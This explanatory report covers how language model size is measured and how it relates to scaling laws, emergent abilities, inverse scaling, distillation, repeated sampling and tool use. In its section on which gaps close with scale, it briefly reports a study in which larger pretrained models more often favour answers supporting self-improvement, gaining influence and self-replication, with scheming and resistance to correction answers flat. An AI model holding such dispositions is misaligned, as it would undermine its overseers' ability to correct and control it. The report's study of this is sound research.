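# Small and Large Language and Multimodal Models: How Capability, Testing and Oversight Change with Size

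## What makes a model small or large?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and the writing aids on phones run on language models. Many models now also take images and sound, using extra components that convert them into a form the model can process. The smallest models in practical use hold a few hundred million learned numbers and fit on a phone, while the largest hold more than two trillion and need a data centre. Developers often release one design in several sizes, so anyone who tests, buys or regulates these systems needs to know which of at least four meanings of "size" is intended.

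Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Llama 3, a family of models Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and that one token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

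That computation is a long chain of multiplications and additions between the input and a fixed set of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. The number of parameters depends mostly on how many layers the model has and how wide each layer is. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers, while the 405-billion version has 126 layers and uses 16,384 numbers per token. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) attributes the differences between them to the number and width of their layers.

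Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text (about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3), and after each batch the training procedure nudges the parameters so that the true next tokens become more probable. Researchers track progress by the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before it)

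Here T is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probability were always 1/2, the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Some papers call this loss log-perplexity.

After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, turns it into an assistant. The Llama Team ran several rounds of post-training, using example responses to instructions and human judgements of which answers were better, and added tool use and safety measures at the same stage. Two models with the same parameter count and pretraining can therefore behave quite differently, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in behaviour to size.

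### Four quantities that go by the name of size

People usually call a model large when it has many parameters. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, but it is a poor guide to how much computation went into training, because developers can train models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

Training compute measures that effort directly, as the number of arithmetic operations in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is also the quantity in which several legal thresholds are set. The standard approximation is

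C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs roughly twice as much again, which adds 4. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

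6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

For 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports for its largest Llama 3 model. The formula covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning and other post-training add to the total, and some developers now use a lot of compute for them.

Older models show that a model with far more parameters can take less compute to train. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, was trained on only 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts its training compute at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the figure for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating multilingual training data, gives an estimate of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which is more than GPT-3 took, although Qwen3-1.7B has under 1%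 as many parameters.

The third quantity, active parameters, matters for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A dense model such as Llama 3 uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The American company Thinking Machines Lab released one such model, Inkling, in July 2026. Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes* reports that most of Inkling's layers contain 256 experts, of which 6 are selected for each token, plus 2 that always run. Of the model's 975 billion parameters, 41 billion (about 4.2%) are active for any one token.

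Inkling is thus very large by memory. All 975 billion parameters have to be kept in memory, since the next token may need different experts, and at 16 bits each they fill nearly 2 terabytes. Its arithmetic per token is closer to that of a dense model with 41 billion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, the N in 6ND is the number of active parameters. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reports 45 trillion training tokens, which gives an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, under a third of the figure for Llama 3 405B. The gap between total parameters and training compute is even wider for Trinity Large, another mixture-of-experts model in the *UberWeb* comparison, which has 400 billion parameters in total but took less training compute than the dense Qwen3-8B.

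| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 |
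| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The fourth quantity is the computation used for each answer, which is roughly 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for every token the model reads or writes. A dense model with 405 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token reply. A model with 8 billion parameters uses the same amount if it writes 25,000 tokens, which is quite possible for a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

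Inkling 2 Mini, from November 2026, complicates the count further because it is a looped model, in which 12 of the 24 layers run three times for every token, reusing the same parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives it 26 billion parameters in total, with 3.1 billion distinct parameters used per text token, or 5.4 billion counting repeats. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), from its developer Thinking Machines Lab, says looping helps the model reach the right answer in fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis, which runs independent benchmarks, found that it wrote about 38% more tokens than the dense Qwen3.8 27B for the same overall score, although the developer's claim could still hold against an unlooped version of the same model. Artificial Analysis also found that Inkling 2 Mini used about 2.8 times less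 computation than Qwen, but that figure is approximate, since the published averages for tokens and active parameters give a ratio nearer 3.6.

### How developers make a small model

The simplest way to make a small model is to train it from scratch. For a fixed training budget, a certain balance of parameters and training tokens gives the lowest loss. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model is near that balance, with about 39 tokens per parameter, while its 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The Llama Team deliberately trained its smaller models far past the balance point because the extra training is a one-off expense that produces a better model for the same cost per answer.

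Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. These outputs can be finished text or the teacher's scores for every possible next token. The scores carry more information than the next token alone because they show which alternatives scored nearly as high. Meta used the scores of its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models when pretraining Llama 3.2 1B, according to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), an engineering paper that builds on that model.

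The remaining route is to compress a model that already exists, by pruning or by quantisation. Pruning removes the parts that contribute least, and further training usually follows to repair the damage. For Inkling 2 Mini, Thinking Machines Lab kept only the 128 most-used of 384 experts in each layer, according to IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先*. Quantisation leaves the number of parameters alone and stores each one at lower precision. The memory follows from multiplication. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs

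8 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 16 GB

and at 4 bits, or half a byte, it needs 4 GB. The first figure is too much for most phones and the second is within reach of some.

Real files are somewhat larger than this because they also store scaling factors and often keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), from PrismML, a company that sells extreme compression, lists a 27-billion-parameter model at 54 GB in 16-bit form, as the arithmetic predicts, but a good 4-bit version at 18 GB rather than the predicted 13.5 GB. With the same overhead, an 8-billion-parameter model would take a little over 5 GB. PrismML's own smallest version of the 27-billion-parameter model uses about 1.1 bits per parameter and takes 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro. Long inputs need more memory while the model runs.

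Losing precision in this way can reduce accuracy, though sometimes very little. Alibaba's MNN-Pocket-0.3B averages 50 points over 11 benchmarks and 49.59 after compression to 4 bits, according to kv.by's *Alibaba представила компактную ИИ-модель MNN-Pocket-0.3B*. An average over short benchmarks may hide larger losses on particular tasks.

Developers combine these methods. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.2 1B began as a pruned model and then went through distillation. Meta also used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models during post-training. Small and large models in the same family therefore seldom differ only in parameter count. The small model may have been trained on different data or acquired behaviors from a teacher model, so a comparison between the two reflects these differences as well as size.

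### Where "small" ends

Published upper limits for the size of a small language model differ by a factor of about a hundred. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the limit at a few hundred million parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building a model into a mobile word game, gives 3 billion as the typical limit, although two of its three example model families exceed that. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical range of 100 million to 5 billion but tests models of up to 7 billion, because most small model families include one of that size. The World Economic Forum's *What is a small language model* (2025) sets the limit at 30 billion, and general reference works go up to 40 billion.

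Many of these numbers reflect a judgement about hardware. *Small Language Models* (2024) set its limit at 5 billion parameters because models of 7 billion still ran mostly in the cloud in September 2024, and it warned that the limit would move as devices gained memory. The limit has since moved. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, describes Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, as able to run on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) settles on a limit of 7 billion, but also records a relative definition, in which a small model is 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest models of the day. Open models now reach 2.8 trillion parameters, so a 200-billion-parameter model would count as small under that definition, though few people running one would call it small.

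In this report, a small model has fewer than about 10 billion parameters, a mid-sized one has 10 to 100 billion, and a large one has more. These cutoffs are arbitrary, but fixed ones are easier to work with. They refer to total parameters, with the active count also given where it matters. Quantisation does not change a model's category, so a 27-billion-parameter model quantised to fit on a phone is still mid-sized. Results from other authors need some care, since a finding about "small models" may concern models with 0.5 billion parameters or 30 billion.

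The small models of late 2026 include MNN-Pocket-0.3B, which takes up 173 MB at 4 bits, and Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, which takes up about 1 GB and is covered in ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*. Muse Glimmer, Qwen3.8 27B and Inkling 2 Mini are mid-sized. Large models range from just over 100 billion parameters to the 2.8 trillion of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, of which 104 billion are active. Product names don't show which group a model belongs to. Inkling Small is a large model by this measure, since The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size* reports that it has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active.

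All of these models have open weights, meaning that the developer has published the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, sometimes with licence conditions (Liquid AI's licence does not cover commercial use by companies with annual revenue of $10 million or more). Anyone can therefore count their parameters. Developers seldom disclose parameter counts for their leading closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published none for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The figures that circulate for closed models are often guesses. The World Economic Forum says GPT-4 has "over 175 billion parameters", but OpenAI never disclosed its count, and the figure appears to be GPT-3's.

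Price is only a weak clue to a model's size when the developer doesn't disclose it. In Artificial Analysis' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores higher than Inkling 2 Mini at about a quarter of the cost per task. The lower cost could reflect a small model, efficient hardware, short answers or a thin profit margin. Most evidence on the effect of size therefore comes from open-weight model families and the few closed families for which developers have published results at several sizes.

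## What do larger models do better, and how predictable is it?

Larger models predict text better than smaller ones, and the improvement is regular enough for developers to plan training runs around it. It is much harder to predict how a lower loss will affect any particular skill.

The best-known formula for the improvement comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted one equation to their final losses:

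L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. Many words can follow "She was born in", for example, and even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability among them. A/N^a is the loss added by limited parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited training text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

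Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their own flagship model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With those constants, the losses for Chinchilla and for a model a tenth of its size, trained on the same text, are:

7 billion parameters: 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.163 ≈ 2.04

70 billion parameters: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

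Increasing the number of parameters tenfold cuts the parameter term by more than half, but the total loss by only about 5%. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rises from 13.1% to 14.4%. Making the model even larger without adding training text could lower the loss by at most another 0.083.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) later reconstructed the data from the original paper's plots and found that the published constants fit the data poorly. The corrected values are roughly E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the two losses become 2.07 and 1.97, so the benefit of ten times more parameters is still about 0.10, but the data term drops from 0.163 to 0.075.

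The corrected constants change the advice on how to split a fixed training budget between parameters and data. At the best split, moving a little compute from data to parameters leaves the loss unchanged, which happens when a × (parameter term) equals b × (data term). For Chinchilla, the corrected constants give about 0.028 for both, so its 20 tokens per parameter was close to the best split. The original constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that Hoffmann and colleagues should have trained a smaller model on more text.

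The equation also has limits that changing its constants cannot remove. Its predicted loss grows without bound as the amount of training data approaches zero, although a model that guesses uniformly among 128,000 tokens has a loss of only ln 128,000, or about 11.8. It also predicts that a larger model is always better for a fixed amount of text, whereas real models can overfit when they are very large relative to their data. The constants are specific to one dataset and one way of splitting text into tokens.

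### A forecast made before training

In 2026 Marin, a research project that develops language models in the open, published a forecast of its largest dense model's final loss before training the model. This is harder than fitting a curve to finished training runs. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the project's description of a smaller model in the same series, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the training run. The large model has 25 billion parameters and, according to Marin's *About Delphi*, was trained on 628 billion tokens, which works out at about 10^23 FLOP.

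The team used another method from Hoffmann and colleagues instead of fitting all the constants of the equation at once. At each compute budget, it trained several models that divided the budget differently between parameters and tokens. The model with 6.7 billion parameters, for example, was trained on only 7 billion tokens with a budget of 3 × 10^20 FLOP, far too few tokens for its size. Such lopsided runs help to locate the best split at each budget, and the scaling law is then a curve through the best models. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) also chose this method in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, partly because the joint fit had proved hard to reproduce.

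Losses change slowly, so the 0.2% error is easier to judge as a share of the expected improvement. With the original Hoffmann constants, a 300-fold increase in compute at around 25 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by roughly 18%, so the forecast error was about 1% of the improvement. This comparison is rough because the data differ, but it suggests the forecast was much better than a guess that loss would keep falling. The project reported this result itself, but it has published the models and the data behind its plots, so others can check it.

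Marin also preregistered a loss for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and the same training compute. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as 2.252. The site that republished the post reports that the run's loss was lower, which is a better result for the model but still a forecasting error.

For both forecasts, the team closely controlled the training recipes. Marin adjusted the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) by a fixed rule as the runs grew longer. A developer who changes the data or the architecture between the small runs and the large one has less reason to expect forecasts to be as accurate.

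### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

Most tokens in the average loss have little to do with any given skill. In a page of solved arithmetic problems, only a few digits depend on getting the sums right. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging loss across tokens discards useful information. Average loss can follow a smooth curve while some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse.

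The dispute over sudden improvements began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, and scores jumped at 13 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. If dangerous abilities can also appear this way, testing small models may not reveal that larger ones will have them.

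Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of solving it is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 10 | Chance that all ten are right |
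|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

If a model's accuracy per step improves steadily from 60% to 95%, its score on a ten-step task rises from 0.6% to 60%. Small test sets make this rise look more sudden. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with 60% accuracy per step has a better than even chance of solving none, which would give it the same score as a model with no ability.

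Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the jumps became smooth curves. Larger test sets showed that the smaller models already did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for nearly right answers.

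The scoring argument explains the shape of many curves, but the jumps still matter. Someone who needs a ten-step calculation needs all ten steps to be right, and a 60% chance of that is very different from a 0.6% chance. The argument also can't be used to predict how large a model must be to reach 95% accuracy per step on a new task. Finally, it assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification because real mistakes tend to cluster in the harder problems and some models go back and correct earlier steps.

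Giving partial credit doesn't remove every sudden jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) identifies tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even under continuous metrics. Because this threshold depends on loss rather than size, a small model trained for long enough could also cross it.

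On multiple-choice tests, a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options, because the option with the highest probability counts as its answer. If the probability of the right answer rises from 20% to 30% but that of one wrong answer rises from 15% to 35%, the model will now get the question wrong.

### Predicting task scores

Researchers have recently made scores more predictable by first predicting how much probability a model will give to correct answers, which changes smoothly with compute. They then convert that probability into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to existing models. Marin does this for MMLU, HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Below about 10^21 FLOP, its models' scores on such tests stay near chance, even though the underlying probabilities are already improving. Llama 3 8B was trained with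 about 700 times that much compute, so this flat stretch mostly affects models that researchers train to forecast the scores of larger ones, and rarely the small models in everyday use.

The format of a test affects both how accurate models are and how much of their performance scale explains. Held and colleagues compared three ways of posing MMLU questions. When the model chose a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss, and the best accuracy was 82.0%. When the model continued the question with the text of an answer, scale explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. When the model saw the lettered options and was scored on the letter together with the full answer, scale explained 61%, and the best accuracy was 81.3%. With this third format, performance on MMLU improved smoothly with compute, although MMLU had been one of the standard examples of emergence. The curve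 relating loss to accuracy also held for models from three outside families: OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

The intermediate step may not always be necessary. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, 2026) describes a scaling law for task accuracy itself, based on models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. The law extends to training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those of the smaller experiments. That is much less than the 300-fold extrapolation of loss, but the two figures come from different projects and don't measure the limits of either method. Hu and colleagues instead train a neural network to make the prediction, arguing that no single simple formula covers tasks that improve, level off and decline.

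The two-step method works best for skills that some models already have. If no existing model has a skill, there are no above-chance scores to fit the S-shaped curve to. This case matters most to a developer worried about a new dangerous capability. A forecast might still show the probability of correct answers rising, but not when the score will start to rise sharply.

### Which gaps close as models grow

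An average can also hide the fact that some kinds of text benefit more from scale than others. Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, with between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. They compared the error on one kind of text with the error on a reference kind:

G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

Here G is the ratio of the two errors, F is the training compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. As compute grows, the gap closes if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive.

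The gaps between academic subjects narrowed as compute increased. In one set of runs, a 100-fold increase in compute reduced loss on science and technology questions from 2.45 to 1.56, and loss on humanities questions from 3.16 to an expected 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and technology loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which gives a Δβ of about −0.05. The gap narrowed more slowly on DCLM Baseline, a dataset of filtered web pages, where humanities loss went from 21% higher to 12% higher. These trend lines don't show where the gaps will settle, because extending the first one to 10^21 FLOP would lower the ratio to 0.92 and put the humanities ahead.

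Loss fell for every variety of English, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English and widened for Sri Lankan and Nigerian English. On one dataset, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but by 10^20 FLOP they were about 5% and 2% behind American English. Varieties from countries with more English speakers online tended to improve more relative to American English, with a correlation above 0.8 across ten varieties. This suggests that the differences come from how much text in each variety the training data contains.

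A further experiment separated the effects of model size and the amount of data. With the number of training tokens fixed, adding parameters changed the gaps between varieties much as adding compute had. Adding tokens to a model with 40 million parameters improved performance on every variety by about the same amount, so the gaps stayed about the same. The uneven gains therefore seem to come from model size, at least in very small models.

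For the third comparison, on AI risk, Held and colleagues used 154 sets of questions that Anthropic had created with the help of language models. They measured the probability each model assigned to the answer that matched a risky behaviour. Answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely as compute increased. The probability of answers that matched scheming or resistance to correction stayed flat or fell slightly, changing by between +0.02 and −0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

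The flat lines are not very reassuring. The models had no post-training, and agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire is very different from acting on it. The largest training budget was also about 7,000 times smaller than Llama 3 8B's.

### When larger models do worse

Performance sometimes gets worse as models get larger, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes examples collected through a public contest. One task asks the model to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the sentence ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" because they predict ordinary text better and had learned the saying more thoroughly, so the memorised ending overrode the instruction.

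In U-shaped scaling, performance first falls and then recovers. A task from the same contest describes a bet and asks whether taking it was a good decision. Accepting a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad decision, even if the person happens to win. But in all the solved examples in the prompt, good decisions turned out well and bad ones turned out badly. A weak model answers more or less at random. A somewhat better one learns to judge by the outcome and gets cases like this wrong, while a model that works out the odds gets them right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows accuracy on this task falling across several earlier models and then reaching about 100% with GPT-4. Those models differed in training as well as size, so the recovery can't be attributed to size alone.

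A downward trend across small models is therefore weak evidence about much larger ones, and so is the lower half of a U-shaped curve. Some errors do keep growing with size (covered in "Which errors and misbehaviours shrink, persist or grow with size?").

### Stored knowledge and reasoning

The benefits of size are easier to predict for knowledge than for reasoning, since facts take up room in the parameters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies to control exactly how much information the text contained. The models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At the higher rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Real text is messier and repeats most facts far less often, so that figure is closer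 to an upper limit than an estimate, but it helps to explain why small models are particularly weak on obscure facts.

Reasoning depends more on applying a procedure correctly many times in a row. Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* that, for the same training budget, factual questions benefited more from extra parameters, while programming tasks benefited more from extra training text. The difference remained after they adjusted for the amount of each kind of material in the data.

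Reasoning and factual recall also respond differently to extra computation when the model answers. A small model can write out intermediate steps, check them and try again, which raises its chance of getting every step right. Extra writing can't recover a date of birth that its parameters don't contain, although a search tool might. Most tests require both recall and reasoning, so a low score on a medical exam, for example, may mean that the model lacks the facts or that it can't combine them. Post-training can also improve reasoning while the pretraining loss stays the same, so neither size nor loss sets a firm limit on what a small model can do.

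## When can a small model match a large one?

Small models regularly match large ones that are a few years older. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered 43.9% of MMLU questions correctly. Llama 3 8B, which came out four years later with under a twentieth as many parameters, answers about 67% even before post-training. MMLU was public by the time Meta collected its training text, so that text may have included some of the questions. Matching a large model of the same date is harder and usually possible only on some tasks. The methods for doing so require more computation, either in training or for each answer.

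### Longer training and better data

The corrected scaling equation for Chinchilla gives a rough estimate of the extra compute needed to train a smaller model to match a larger one. A 20-billion-parameter model would need about 16 trillion tokens of the same kind of text to reach the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which would take 3.3 times as much training compute. After training, the smaller model uses 3.5 times less compute for each token it reads or writes, so its total compute falls below Chinchilla's once it has processed about 14 trillion tokens. A popular product can process that many, but a research model probably won't.

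The equation also implies a minimum size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text would reach a loss of 2.00, still above Chinchilla's 1.97. The minimum size applies only to one dataset and one model design, and developers can lower it by improving either.

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar and colleagues (2023) used better data to train phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The data consisted of about 7 billion tokens of filtered code, plus textbook-style material written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the HumanEval programming problems on the first try, while StarCoder, a general code model 12 times larger, solved 33.6%. Some of phi-1's training exercises resembled the test, but a version retrained without the closest matches still beat StarCoder. HumanEval's problems are short, so these scores are weak evidence of how well phi-1 would handle larger programming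 projects.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Because GPT-3.5 wrote part of its training data, phi-1 is also an example of distillation. When the teacher's scores are available, the student can learn from them directly by minimising

loss = −Σ q(v) × log p(v)

for each position in the text, where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, q is the teacher's probability for that token and p is the student's. In ordinary pretraining, q is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others, whereas a teacher spreads it over several plausible tokens.

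Distillation from finished text can also transfer reasoning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its 671-billion-parameter model R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The smaller model with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Some of its mathematical ability predated the distillation, because DeepSeek built it from a model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics.

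A developer without a teacher model can use reinforcement learning instead of distillation. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, which puts weak models at a disadvantage. DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while distillation reached 72.6%.

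The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compares two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through one round of distillation. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. A different kind of distillation, in which the student wrote the solutions and the teacher scored each token, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 90% of the problems at least once in 64 tries, the same share as before, so the training had mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Distillation raised that share to 93.3%, a difference of only one problem because AIME 2024 has 30.

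A small model trained on a large model's answers may copy its style more easily than its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the trained models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but the training closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT on tasks that the training data barely covered.

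It is less clear how much the leading companies rely on distillation. They have good reason to use it. In late 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it said did better on several benchmarks. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had used an unreleased larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, to improve Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in January 2025 that any larger model was involved in training Sonnet. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* suggests that companies now often distil one finished model into the smaller models in its family, but presents all such claims as estimates.

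### More computation per answer

A developer can also leave a small model as it is and let it try more often. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

To benefit from multiple answers, the user needs a way to recognise the right one. Running a program against tests or checking a formal proof can do this. Without a checker, picking one of the ten answers at random still gives a 10% chance of being right. Taking the most common answer works better if the wrong answers vary, but it fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

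An imperfect checker causes more trouble the weaker the model is. The last column of this table assumes a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 17% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | 69% |

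Assuming that repeated attempts are independent can overstate their benefit. A model that scores 10% on a test may solve the same tenth of the problems every time and never solve the rest, so more attempts would not raise its score.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured the effects of making more attempts and of checking them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 found a right answer to 82.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% with 10,000. But when the best automatic method chose among the attempts, the score rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because the method failed to pick out many of the right answers the model had produced.

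An 8-billion-parameter model can attempt a problem 50 times with about as much arithmetic as a 405-billion-parameter model uses to answer once. Which option works better depends on how hard the problem is. Snell and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* that a small model given extra computation could outperform one about 14 times larger on problems the small model sometimes solved. The larger model still did better on the hardest problems.

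Reasoning models use the extra computation to write longer answers as well as more of them. A preview version of OpenAI's o3, an early example, scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to François Chollet, who created the puzzles (quoted in Willison, 2024). GPT-4o had scored 5%. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore came from training the model to reason and from the computation it already used at the lower setting.

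### Tools and specialisation

A calculator does arithmetic better than a language model of any size. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick and colleagues taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to call simple tools while writing. With a calculator, the model solved 29.4% of a set of arithmetic word problems, while GPT-3, without one, solved 10.0%. Searching Wikipedia helped less. With it, the small model answered 48.8% of a set of trivia questions, while GPT-3 answered 65.9% from memory. A search helps only if the model searches for the right thing and understands the results. Large models can use tools too, so a large model regains some of its lead when both have them.

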